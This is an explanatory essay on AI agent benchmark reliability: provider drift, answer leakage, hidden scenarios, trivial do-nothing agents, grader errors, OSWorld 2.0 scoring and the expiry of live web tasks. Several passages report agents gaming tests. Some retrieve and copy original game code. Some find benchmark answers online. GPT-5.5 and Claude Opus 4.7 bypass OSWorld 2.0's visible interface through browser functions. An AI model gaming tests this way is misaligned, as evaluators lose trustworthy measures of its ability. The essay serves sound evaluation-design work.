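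They also found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various providers, could by default send one request to a 4-bit (FP4) version of a model and the next to an 8-bit (FP8) version. Storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory but can make the model less accurate. One rollout may contain dozens of requests, so an agent could switch between versions mid-task.

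Kapoor and Stroebl did not measure how much these changes affected their scores. *GameLogicBench* gives an idea of how much a new version can matter, because Che and colleagues tested two releases each of two DeepSeek models under separate names. With Claude Code, the April release of DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 25.0% of tasks and the August release solved 41.7%. The smaller V4 Flash went from 16.7% to 31.9%. If the provider had made either change silently, anyone repeating the earlier test would have got a score at least 15 points higher than the published one, with no obvious explanation.

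When a model's weights are public, as DeepSeek R1's are, evaluators can avoid the problem by downloading one version and running it themselves. With a proprietary model, they can only record the date and the most specific version name available. They also cannot match OpenAI's low, medium and high reasoning effort settings to another company's, because OpenAI does not disclose how much computation each one allows.

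### Working copies that resist change

Evaluators who run a copy of a website on their own machines no longer depend on the vendor, but the copy may still be hard to modify. Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether an agent can use WebArena's online shop in German. The menus, product descriptions and error messages may be stored in different places. The grader may also check for an English phrase, and would then reject a correct German answer.

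In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that website copies are so complex that it is hard to alter their design or content deliberately. Many environments also use programming languages that AI researchers seldom know, or depend on large databases and phone emulators. As a result, they write, researchers cannot change one feature and rerun the test, so they usually have only anecdotes to explain an agent's failures.

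*OpenApps* replaces such copies with six simple applications written in Python: a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. YAML text files define the entire starting state, including colors, fonts, calendar entries and messages. An evaluator can switch to a dark theme or make the calendar busier by editing a few lines. Each run begins from a fresh copy of these files and needs less than 10 MB of memory.

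The grader gives a reward of 1 if the complete final state matches the intended one and 0 otherwise. An agent that adds the right calendar entry but also deletes a message fails. Because the grader does not use the screen, a new font or color cannot break it.

Ullrich and colleagues used this design to measure how much the applications' appearance and content matter. They gave seven agents 15 easy tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list, in eight variations. Some changed the theme or used a hard-to-read font. Others translated the content into German, made descriptions longer, or added misleading or hostile text. Across more than 10,000 runs, the success rate of the small model Kimi-VL ranged from 63% in one version to 4% in another, excluding tasks it never solved in any version. On the task of sending a message, the success rates of larger models also varied, from 42% to 0% for GPT-4o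 and from 75% to 20% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

The figures for GPT-4o and Claude come from a single task chosen as an example, so they probably exaggerate the usual effect. Some of the variations are also closer to attacks than to redesigns, such as a banner falsely announcing that the task is complete. Kimi-VL did worst with hostile text and with German. Ordinary changes such as a dark theme also had effects. With a dark theme, UI-TARS, an agent that works only from screenshots, did worse and repeated its actions nearly twice as often. Switching to German helped some agents and harmed others.

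These are models from 2025, and newer ones may vary less. The experiment still shows a weakness of tests with a fixed environment. For three of the agents, success varied more than twice as much across all versions as within a single one. A group could reproduce such an agent's score on one calendar quite closely and learn little about how it would do on another. This flexibility comes with less realism, since the six applications are much simpler than the commercial products they represent.

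### Why designers keep things closed

It makes sense to keep parts of a benchmark secret because public answers can enter a model's training data, and an agent with internet access can find them during the test. The second problem occurred in the eight AssistantBench cases where agents came across the correct answer online. Kapoor and Stroebl found these cases by having a language model read the agents' logs. From the final answers alone, they would have looked like ordinary successes.

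*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of search-time contamination. In the mildest, the search results include URLs that contain the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, which lead the agent toward material about the test. In more serious cases, a page reveals some of the question's context, which narrows the search. In the worst, a page contains both the question and its answer, so the agent only has to copy the answer.

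Programming tasks can also leak through public code. Che and colleagues created most of the 23 largest tasks in *GameLogicBench* by removing a working component from a public game project and asking the agent to rebuild it. The original code remained online. They normally block internet access, but they also ran five combinations of model and scaffold on these tasks with access allowed. Four of the five retrieved the original code, and all four scored higher than they had without access.

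With 23 tasks, one extra success adds 4.3 points, so chance could account for a small rise. If open network access made no difference, all four scores would still rise about one time in sixteen. Access could also help an agent legitimately, such as by letting it read Godot's manual. The stronger evidence of copying comes from the logs, where the team found agents directly reusing code they had retrieved. Keeping the benchmark's own files secret would not have prevented this, because the agents copied from the original projects.

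### A fixed collection in place of live search

Designers of research tasks can avoid both a changing search engine and leaked answers by giving agents a fixed set of documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this in *BrowseComp-Plus* for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. BrowseComp supplies only questions and answers, so they first had to find pages that proved each answer.

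They gave OpenAI's model o3 each question with its answer and asked it for supporting pages. o3 failed on 124 questions, and the team dropped another 137 because it could not download a page that o3 had cited. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005. When evidence was missing, the students searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. This left 830 questions. To make the search difficult, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and added pages that Google returned for them. The finished collection has 100,195 documents.

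Because the documents stay the same, evaluators can measure the effect of changing the search method. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, an old method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that compares meanings. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | With BM25 | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
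| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second of these six models with BM25 and last with the better search method. If each developer had used its own search engine, nobody could have told whether a lead came from the model or the engine. The models are old, but the same problem can arise in any test with live search. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the relevant documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the documents.

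A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. To test whether this mattered, the team expanded it to 9.8 million. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the neural search method but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The team concluded that the larger collection would not change how the systems compare. The test is thin evidence for today's agents, because it covered only two weak models, which made fewer than two searches per question, while GPT-5 made more than twenty.

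Other researchers have since been able to change the benchmark because all its parts are available. *CORE* (2026) uses a version with the same questions but an independent collection of 553 million documents. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) keeps the original documents but replaces the search engine with command-line tools, which its agents use to look through the files. Neither change would be possible if the benchmark relied on a commercial search service.

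*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader alternative, a free search service that covers two snapshots of the web. One has about 87 million English pages from 2022, and the other has more than 180 million pages from late 2024. The same query always returns the same ranking. When an agent requests a page by its address, the service returns the text saved in the snapshot, even if the live page has since changed or disappeared. Researchers must sign a license to use the older snapshot, but they can download the code and run the service themselves. Ning and colleagues report that research systems did about as well with it as with commercial search.

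The two designs suit different purposes. *BrowseComp-Plus* guarantees that the evidence for every question is present, but it includes only questions for which o3 and the students could find proof, and these may be easier than the rest. *DeepResearchGym* can serve many kinds of question, though a snapshot from 2024 won't contain the answer to one about 2026. Both give up some realism, which *CAFE* (2026), a study of how to train search agents, names as the advantage of live search. A fixed collection also doesn't help if a model has already learned the answers in training. One part of *BrowseComp-Plus* is still closed, because its grader is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI controls.

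### Hiding the test from the agent

Designers can also publish the environment but hide the scenarios used for grading. *GameLogicBench* gives the agent the whole game project and one example scenario, which it can run any number of times. The grader then tests the result in 2 to 12 scenarios per task, with different layouts and inputs. In one task, the agent has to make a character climb steps. The example has a single step, which the character approaches from one side. A scored scenario reverses the direction and adds a wall too high to climb.

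Che and colleagues measured how much harder the hidden scenarios make the test by grading 36 tasks on the public example alone. Of 488 solutions that had failed the full test, 418 passed, and the average solve rate rose by 58 points. Hiding the scenarios does not prevent other researchers from studying or changing the game.

Designers can also generate tasks automatically so that agents are less likely to have seen them before. *WorkArena++* creates each task variant from a number called a seed. Boisvert and colleagues reserve seeds 0 to 9 for evaluation and leave the rest for developing agents. But anyone can generate the reserved variants, so this works only if developers choose not to train on them. An evaluator who needed more protection could pick new seeds after receiving the finished agent, but would then be comparing agents on slightly different tasks.

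An evaluator can stop agents from looking up solutions with an *allow-list*, which blocks every network address except those on it. *GameLogicBench* allows only the service that runs the model, which suits tasks where the agent already has all the files it needs. A longer list might let the agent install software or read documentation, but any added site could also contain the solution. For open-ended web research, an allow-list would remove most of what the benchmark is meant to test, so a fixed collection of documents is better.

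If some part has to stay secret, an outside evaluator can run the test on everyone else's behalf. For OSWorld's verified leaderboard, XLANG runs developers' agents on its own systems and publishes the logs. Developers must let XLANG publish the scaffold, but they may keep access to the model private. "Trusted" institutions may send in their own records instead, which is a weaker check because XLANG does not run the agent itself.

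The same arrangement can work for private tasks, with the benchmark's owner running agents that others submit. Kapoor and Stroebl hope to test agents on the private sets of GAIA and AssistantBench through such secure portals. A portal would give them comparable scores, but they would still have to trust that the owner's tasks and grader were sound, unless someone independent could also read them.

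## Trivial tasks: scores that repeat but reveal little

MiniWoB, a collection of tiny web pages from 2017, avoids most of the problems described so far. Each page has one small task, such as clicking a named button or choosing a date, and a script in the page grades the result. The pages run on an ordinary computer, need no account and don't change unless an evaluator edits them. But the tasks are so small that an agent could pass all of them and still be unable to book a flight. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) count work of this kind among the "simple simulated settings" that web agents operated in before moving to real websites.

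A task can be trivial for three reasons. It may be too short or easy for current agents, as the spreadsheet task would be if it ended once the file was open. It may offer a shortcut, such as a finished march.csv in another folder, which the agent can copy without touching the spreadsheet. Or the grader may accept the starting state, so that an agent passes by doing nothing. A task that is only too easy can still be sound, but shortcuts and do-nothing passes are worse because they reward something other than the ability the designer wanted to test.

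### Why a task that everyone passes ranks no one

Suppose ten systems each attempt a task once and *k* of them pass. The task separates each system that passed from each that failed, or *k*(10 − *k*) of the 45 possible pairs. That is 25 pairs if five systems pass, nine if nine pass, and none if all pass or all fail. If a share *p* of *M* systems pass, the task separates *M*²*p*(1 − *p*) pairs, where *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a result that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise.

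High variance doesn't guarantee a useful task, since some of it may be luck. If system *i* passes with probability *pᵢ*, then

*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of the *pᵢ* + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

The variance of single-run pass/fail results on a task is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average of the systems' pass probabilities *pᵢ*. This total is the sum of the variance of the *pᵢ*, which comes from real differences between systems, and the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which comes from chance within each system. If every system has an even chance of passing, the total is 0.25 and all of it comes from chance. If half the systems always pass and half always fail, the total is again 0.25, but all of it comes from real differences. Real differences can therefore produce a variance of at most *p*(1 − *p*), and repeated runs average out chance without raising that limit.

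### Short tasks: OSWorld

Most tasks in the original OSWorld need few actions. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) gives a minimal sequence of actions for each of the 369 tasks, which two graduate students worked out and checked by performing it in the benchmark's virtual machine. The average ranged from 4.6 actions per task in the image editor GIMP to 13.6 in the spreadsheet program Calc. Some groups of actions need only one screenshot, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. If each such group counts as one step, Calc tasks average 5.9 steps.

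The tasks needed few steps but were still hard for agents in mid-2025. The best agent that Abhyankar and colleagues list solved 42.5% of them, and the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed five leading models with scores between 78.7% and 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified, the maintained version of the benchmark. The human baseline is 72.4%, according to gentic.news.

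At a score of 85% on OSWorld, the variance per task is still about half its maximum, so the benchmark is still somewhat informative. But the standard error of such a score is 1.9 points, and the top four of the five models are within two points of each other, so OSWorld can no longer rank those four.

### A search engine as a shortcut: WebVoyager

WebVoyager tests agents on 15 live websites, and by early 2025 some developers were reporting success rates near 90%. Xue and colleagues doubted that web agents were that good, so they built a deliberately simple agent that writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there, without operating the website. It solved 51% of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager.

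They then assembled a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. The team took 225 tasks from earlier collections, discarding or rewriting those that were ambiguous or no longer possible, and added 75 new ones. The team tested six agents, started each on the right website and told it not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt, and a third settled disagreements.

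OpenAI's Operator came first with 61%. Of the newer agents, only Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 beat SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The search-only agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample, including nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones.

Xue and colleagues attribute the fall from 90% to WebVoyager's narrow range of sites, its simple tasks (many written by a language model), the shortcuts, and an automatic grader whose judgments often differed from people's. Their experiment can't separate the effects of these causes, because the tasks, the graders and the rule about Google all changed together. The search-only agent gives clearer evidence, because it used the same method on both benchmarks and its score fell by more than half.

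By June 2026 the best WebVoyager score had reached 97.1%, according to gentic.news, which leaves almost no room to distinguish the top agents. Online-Mind2Web stayed difficult for longer, and GPT-5 scored at most 42% on it on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

### Passing by doing nothing: τ-bench

The customer-service test τ-bench (TAU-bench in the cost table) includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is that nothing changes, which is also what happens if the agent does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for a GPT-4o agent in the original 2024 τ-bench paper. The successor to τ-bench, τ²-bench, also appeared in 2025.

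An agent that takes no action passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, or 38%, which makes other scores hard to interpret. An agent that scores 60% has passed 30 tasks, but it may have solved anywhere from 11 to 30 of the 31 that require action.

The impossible requests are worth keeping because recognizing them is part of the agent's job. A stricter grader could also check that the agent tells the customer why the change is impossible. This would catch an agent that stays silent, but not one that refuses every request with a standard excuse.

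### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch such faults before release. It is based on two conditions. *Task validity* means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. The airline tasks fail this condition because an agent can pass without knowing any of the ticket rules. *Outcome validity* means the grader reports a success if and only if the agent has succeeded. SWE-bench Verified does not meet this condition, since its tests accept some wrong fixes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard were incorrect for this reason.

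Under the checklist's task-validity criteria, designers should specify software versions, clear anything left over from the previous task, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and supply an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible. KernelBench, a test of GPU programming, left the correct answers in the GPU's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

The items on outcome validity depend on the grader. A script that searches a reply for the right answer should not accept a reply that lists every possible answer. Random test inputs must be able to expose errors. For example, the function ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so a program that always returns zero would pass a test that used only negative numbers.

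The team reviewed 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won conference awards, and assessed ten of them in detail. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. Weak tests inflated scores on KernelBench by 31 percentage points. The ten benchmarks were popular and open-source, so the proportions may not hold for the hundreds of others. However, fewer people have looked for mistakes in obscure benchmarks.

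A third part of the checklist, on reporting, recommends publishing a trivial agent's score next to those of real agents. Zhu and colleagues also applied the whole checklist during the development of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws. They report that this reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and that cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

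The checklist is no defense against saturation. A benchmark could satisfy both validity conditions and still be so easy that every system passes.

### Trivial agents, chained tasks and retirement

A do-nothing agent uses no tokens, so designers have little reason not to run one, but it detects only one fault. On WebVoyager it would presumably have scored close to zero and so would not have revealed the shortcut through Google. Designers need several trivial agents, each testing a different way their own grader might wrongly give credit: one that guesses, one that refuses, and one that only searches.

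Subtracting the trivial agent's score from a real agent's score is an unreliable correction, because it assumes that the real agent also passes every task the trivial agent passes. The GPT-4o agent did not, since its 35% is lower than the trivial agent's score, and its corrected score would be negative. Repairing the tasks is safer. Until that is done, designers can report results on the tasks the trivial agent passes separately.

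When tasks are merely too easy, designers can make them harder without starting again. *AgentCE-Bench* adjusts difficulty by changing the number of gaps and decoys. *ChainWorld* (2026) joins existing OSWorld tasks into longer ones, choosing tasks that can follow one another and reusing their graders. If an agent passes 85% of single tasks and each result is independent, it will complete a chain of four about 52% of the time (0.85⁴), close to the 50% rate at which the variance of a pass/fail result is highest.

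The chain's lower score can be misleading. If the four results are independent, the chain's grade adds no information to the four separate grades, and it doesn't show which tasks failed. Chaining adds information only when length causes failures, for instance because the agent forgets earlier steps or an early mistake spoils a later task. That is a good reason to grade each task as well as the whole chain.

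Designers can also retire tasks that every system solves, as Terminal-Bench has done between versions. Suppose all systems pass the same 80 tasks out of 100, and two of them score 90% and 85% overall. On the remaining 20 tasks, they score 50% and 25%. The gap grows from 5 to 25 percentage points, but it still consists of five tasks, so the evidence that one system is better has not changed. A run without the 80 tasks costs perhaps a fifth as much, but nobody will notice if a later system fails one of them.

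### Longer workflows: OSWorld 2.0

XLANG replaced OSWorld's short tasks with long ones in *OSWORLD 2.0*, released in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, up from about 30 on the original.

In one task the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guide, finds receipts in an email account, matches them with bank charges and recovers the employee's details from an earlier claim. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask the user, who is played by a language model. The designers wanted steps that depend on one another and rejected chains of unrelated chores, a different approach from *ChainWorld*'s. To keep the tasks repeatable, they built their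 own versions of 31 websites.

Long tasks give agents more room to find loopholes. For every task, a coding agent wrote tests of the grader, two people worked through the task from start to finish, and several leading agents attempted it. If each person took the median time per task, the human work alone would total about 350 hours. The team looked for correct work that the grader rejected and for undeserved passes. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route could pass.

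Some shortcuts remain. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their attempts, for instance by extracting data through the browser's programming functions. *OSWORLD 2.0* treats this as a safety problem, but it also undermines the validity of the tasks if the aim is to measure how well agents use the visible interface.

The new tasks lowered scores. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The better models completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes, so at that date the longest tasks could not rank the models either.

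It is just as hard to measure the ability of a system that fails every task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* analyzes eight systems with the Rasch model, in which the chance of success rises with a system's ability and falls with a task's difficulty. One of the eight had the same result on every task, almost certainly failure. The Rasch model has no finite estimate for that system's ability, because however low the estimate, a lower one would fit the results better.

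The benchmark is hard only partly because its tasks are long. Of the tasks that take people under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. One of these tasks requires closing a pop-up that moves around the screen. People do this easily, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be.

### Finished tasks and partial credit

The grader checks an average of 27 points per task and produces two scores. Epoch AI, which tracks the results, defines binary accuracy as the percentage of tasks that pass every check, and the partial score as the average fraction of checks passed. The table shows the results available in early December 2026, with the best result from the June paper for comparison.

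| Model | Source and version | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, top entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, August version | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, August version | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, August version | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
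| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline part of August version | not listed | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Designers, June version | 20.6% | 54.8% |

The leaderboard figures come from *OSWorld 2.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark. The page doesn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's figures appear in Vellum's summary of Anthropic's launch table, and the others appear in the Steel.dev tracker.

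The best binary score has more than doubled in under six months, to 44%. At that score, the variance per task is almost at its maximum, so the benchmark is now about as informative as it will ever be for the strongest models. Scores are still hard to compare. According to Steel.dev, the August 8 version changed both tasks and grading, and Anthropic made further changes for its Fable 5.1 run. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at the same effort and with the same tools, but the scores differ by 13 points without an explanation, far more than the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

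Partial credit helps when few agents finish any tasks, because it distinguishes an agent that missed one last check from one that never got started. But a partial score can be mistaken for a success rate. When Simular announced a partial score of 73% for its agent Sai, Cross (2026) called it a success rate in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* and concluded that roughly three-quarters of the tasks could run without human help. Steel.dev lists Sai's binary score, which counts only fully completed tasks, as 28.25%.

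The two scores can rank models differently. In the June results, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7, 49.5% against 48.9%, but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. Steel.dev ranks by partial score and Epoch AI charts binary accuracy, so the two trackers may put the same models in opposite order. Opus 5's failures also evidently cluster in particular tasks, which means the 27 checks per task are not independent measurements. If they were, an agent that passed 78% of them would complete about one task in a thousand, whereas Opus 5 completes more than four in ten.

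### What harder tasks do to the bill

In its best setting, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0, or $7,800 for one pass. Five passes would cost nearly as much as the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Weaker models were much cheaper. MiniMax M3 cost about $2.40 per task but completed only 4.6% of the tasks.

OSWorld 2.0 costs more to run than OSWorld-Verified, but it did not separate Opus 4.8 from GPT-5.5 more clearly. Opus 4.8 led by 4.8 points over 369 tasks on OSWorld-Verified and by 7.6 points over 108 tasks on OSWorld 2.0. If results on different tasks are independent, the lead is about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference on the older benchmark and 1.5 times on the newer one. The harder tasks widened the gap, but having fewer of them widened the margin of error slightly more. OSWorld 2.0's longer tasks can test things that the shorter ones can't, such as whether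 an agent notices an email that arrives halfway through. Deciding which of two similar models is better would take more tasks or repeated runs, at $25 to $72 per attempt for these two.

Evaluators could save money by stopping agents earlier, but this changes the result. With a limit of 500 steps, Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks when it took one action per step, and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. With a limit of 150 steps, Snorkel AI lists 4.6% for Opus 4.7 and still 13.0% for GPT-5.5. The cost of the Opus run fell from about $3,900 to $1,000. The lower limit mostly lowered the score of Opus because it took one action at a time, while GPT-5.5 combines several actions in each step and averages only 95 steps per task.

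## Fluctuation in the outside world: websites, services and answers that change

OSWorld 2.0 comes with its own websites because changes to a live website can alter a task even when the benchmark's files stay the same.

| What changes | Invented example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Page structure | A shop moves its prices to another part of the page | The grader looks in the wrong place and fails correct work |
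| Existence of a page | A museum deletes its list of opening hours | Every agent fails |
| Date | The task asks for a flight on a day that has passed | The airline's site refuses the date and every agent fails |
| Facts | The cheapest laptop sells out | The grader fails the new correct answer and passes the old one |
| Access | A site shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out | Agents fail for some evaluators and not for others |

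Most drift lowers scores, but a changed fact can also raise them, because an agent that remembers the old answer from its training will pass while one that reads the current page will fail. Blocked access makes results especially hard to compare, since it can depend on the evaluator's network address and browser as well as the date.

### A hotel search that depends on the page's layout

One OSWorld task asks the agent to find the cheapest hotel in New York City on TripAdvisor for two adults next weekend. In its review of the benchmark, Epoch AI singles this task out as particularly brittle because the grader checks the final page using absolute XPaths. An XPath gives an element's position in a web page, and an absolute one lists every level from the top down. A simplified example is /html/body/div[3]/div[2]/span, which means the third block in the body of the page, then the second block inside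 it, then the text inside that.

Suppose TripAdvisor adds a banner above the search results. The banner becomes a new block, the old third block becomes the fourth, and the grader's path now points to the wrong element. A person looking at the screen would see nothing wrong, but the grader would return 0 for every agent, even one that chose the right city, dates and number of guests, until someone corrected the path.

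The task is set for "next weekend", so it doesn't expire, but the hotels and prices change from week to week. A stored hotel name would be out of date within days, which is presumably why the script checks parts of the page instead. The script could be less rigid, for example by looking for a field labeled "check-in". This would still work if the site added a banner, but not if it changed the label.

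Drift is easy to confuse with grader error. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the verdict would have been right when the benchmark came out. The TripAdvisor script presumably worked until the page changed. Another OSWorld task asks for rental cars at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but its grader requires noon for both pickup and return, which the instruction never mentions. A spreadsheet task has a stored answer of 24.93, where Epoch AI calculates 25.27. Freezing TripAdvisor would protect the hotel task, but freezing wouldn't fix the other two, because their graders were wrong from the start.

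### How fast tasks expire

Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, shows roughly how fast web tasks go out of date. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) adapted part of it for testing agents on the live web. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites the *WebCanvas* finding that 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks expired within one year. It also cites an estimate by Xue and colleagues, who created Online-Mind2Web, that nearly half of the original tasks were out of date within two years.

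These figures don't fit a single steady rate. If 12% of the remaining tasks expired each year, a benchmark would lose 23% of its tasks in two years, and losing half in that time would take a rate of 29% a year. The two teams may have used different samples or different standards for when a task has expired, so a designer can't safely rely on either rate.

More recently, *WebHarbor* (2026), a project that rebuilds websites for offline use, found that 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were outdated and that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web. Another group running the tasks from a different network might be blocked less often.

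Evaluators also have to decide how to count blocked tasks. If sites block 38% of the tasks and an agent solves 70% of the rest, it scores 70% if the blocked tasks are dropped and 43% if they count as failures. Dropping them may mean that each agent is scored on a different set of tasks, although it seems fairer. When *WebHarbor* compared three agents on Online-Mind2Web, only 139 of the 300 tasks were valid for all three.

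Desktop benchmarks can also change over time. Epoch AI found that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data from the internet. One reviewer sorted all 361 tasks (the set without Google Drive), and another rechecked a random sample. The figure is for how many tasks could break, not how many already had. It is separate from the roughly 10% of tasks with serious errors.

About 36 tasks are therefore at risk. If seven of them broke, an agent that used to solve all seven would lose two points, which equals the spread among the top four models in R&D World's June list. Agents tested on the same day would mostly lose those points together, so their order might not change, but comparing a new score with one from last year is riskier.

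### An audit of 150 failures

Counts of outdated tasks don't show how often drift causes a wrong grade. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined this directly in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* by reviewing 150 public rollouts that five benchmarks had graded as failures.

They sorted the rollouts into genuine failures, in which the agent had not done the task; grader errors, in which it had; broken tasks; and unclear cases. A task counted as broken if its instruction was impossible, its reference answer was outdated, or its environment stopped the agent from finishing. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labeled all 150 rollouts from the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. The models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure in 74 cases. Two groups of people then labeled those 74, plus 30 on which the models had agreed, without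 seeing the models' labels or each other's. A majority vote settled disagreements. For the remaining 46, the team kept the label that both models had given.

| Benchmark | Failed rollouts | Grader error | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
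| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). Of all verdicts, 10.7% were wrong because of grader errors and 4.7% because of broken tasks.

WebArena and AssistantBench had the same share of wrong verdicts, but for different reasons. WebArena's answer matching was too strict, although its self-hosted websites had not changed. In one case it failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. On AssistantBench, broken search engines and CAPTCHAs stopped five agents, and the reviewers found no grader errors. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. A frozen environment would help AssistantBench but not WebArena, which needs a better grader.

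WorkArena had no broken tasks, even though it runs on a platform that ServiceNow hosts. Depending on another company's service may matter less when the company reserves copies of it for evaluation than when it tries to block bots.

OSWorld's two broken rollouts involved a task that was impossible from the start, because it asks for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data. Changing or blocked services can explain the remaining five failures out of 150 (3.3%), all of them on AssistantBench. Grader error was three times as common in this sample.

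The rates for individual benchmarks are imprecise because the samples are small. With five broken rollouts in 23, AssistantBench's true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 42%, and WorkArena's could be as high as 14%. Labeling the rollouts also required judgment, and on the 104 that people and models all reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Because Dong and colleagues examined only failures, they could not detect cases where a grader had accepted an outdated answer.

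### What each remedy freezes

Designers can hold different parts of the outside world still.

| Remedy | What stays fixed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshed live tasks | The general purpose of each task | Websites, answers and access still change, and so does the wording |
| Cached pages | The pages that someone saved | An agent may ask for a page that nobody saved |
| Self-hosted sites | Software, content and starting state | Evaluators can afford only a few sites |
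| Offline mirrors | An imitation of a real site at one date | The real site moves on, and some functions may be missing |
| Generated sites | An invented site | It may resemble no site that people use |

In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) still test Microsoft's browser agents on live sites. They refresh time-sensitive tasks before testing and average the results of three runs. They use a commercial browser-hosting service to get past bot detection, then rerun any blocked tasks without it. They also updated 270 tasks in their own benchmark, WebTailBench, to replace old dates and clarify the wording.

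Refreshing the tasks keeps them solvable, but scores from before and after a refresh come from slightly different tests. Averaging three runs reduces the effect of chance, but doesn't help if the same site is down for all three.

Pan and colleagues make live grading less fragile by checking only the steps that a task requires. Their 542 tasks have 2,439 such checks, about 4.5 each, and the checks ignore unimportant changes to the page. They also provide tools that let other people record and update tasks, though someone still has to do that work for as long as the benchmark is in use.

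Cached pages need no such upkeep, but Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebAnything* that an agent can interact only with what the recording captured. If the designer saved a hotel's page for May 16 and the agent tries May 17, the archive has nothing to return. Mind2Web originally avoided this problem by asking agents only to predict the next action at each step of a recorded visit. This makes results easy to reproduce, but an agent gets no credit for taking a different, equally good route.

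Self-hosted sites such as WebArena's let agents take any route and make lasting changes, but WebArena has only a handful of sites. Mirrors apply the same approach to many more sites by imitating real ones.

### How faithful the mirrors are

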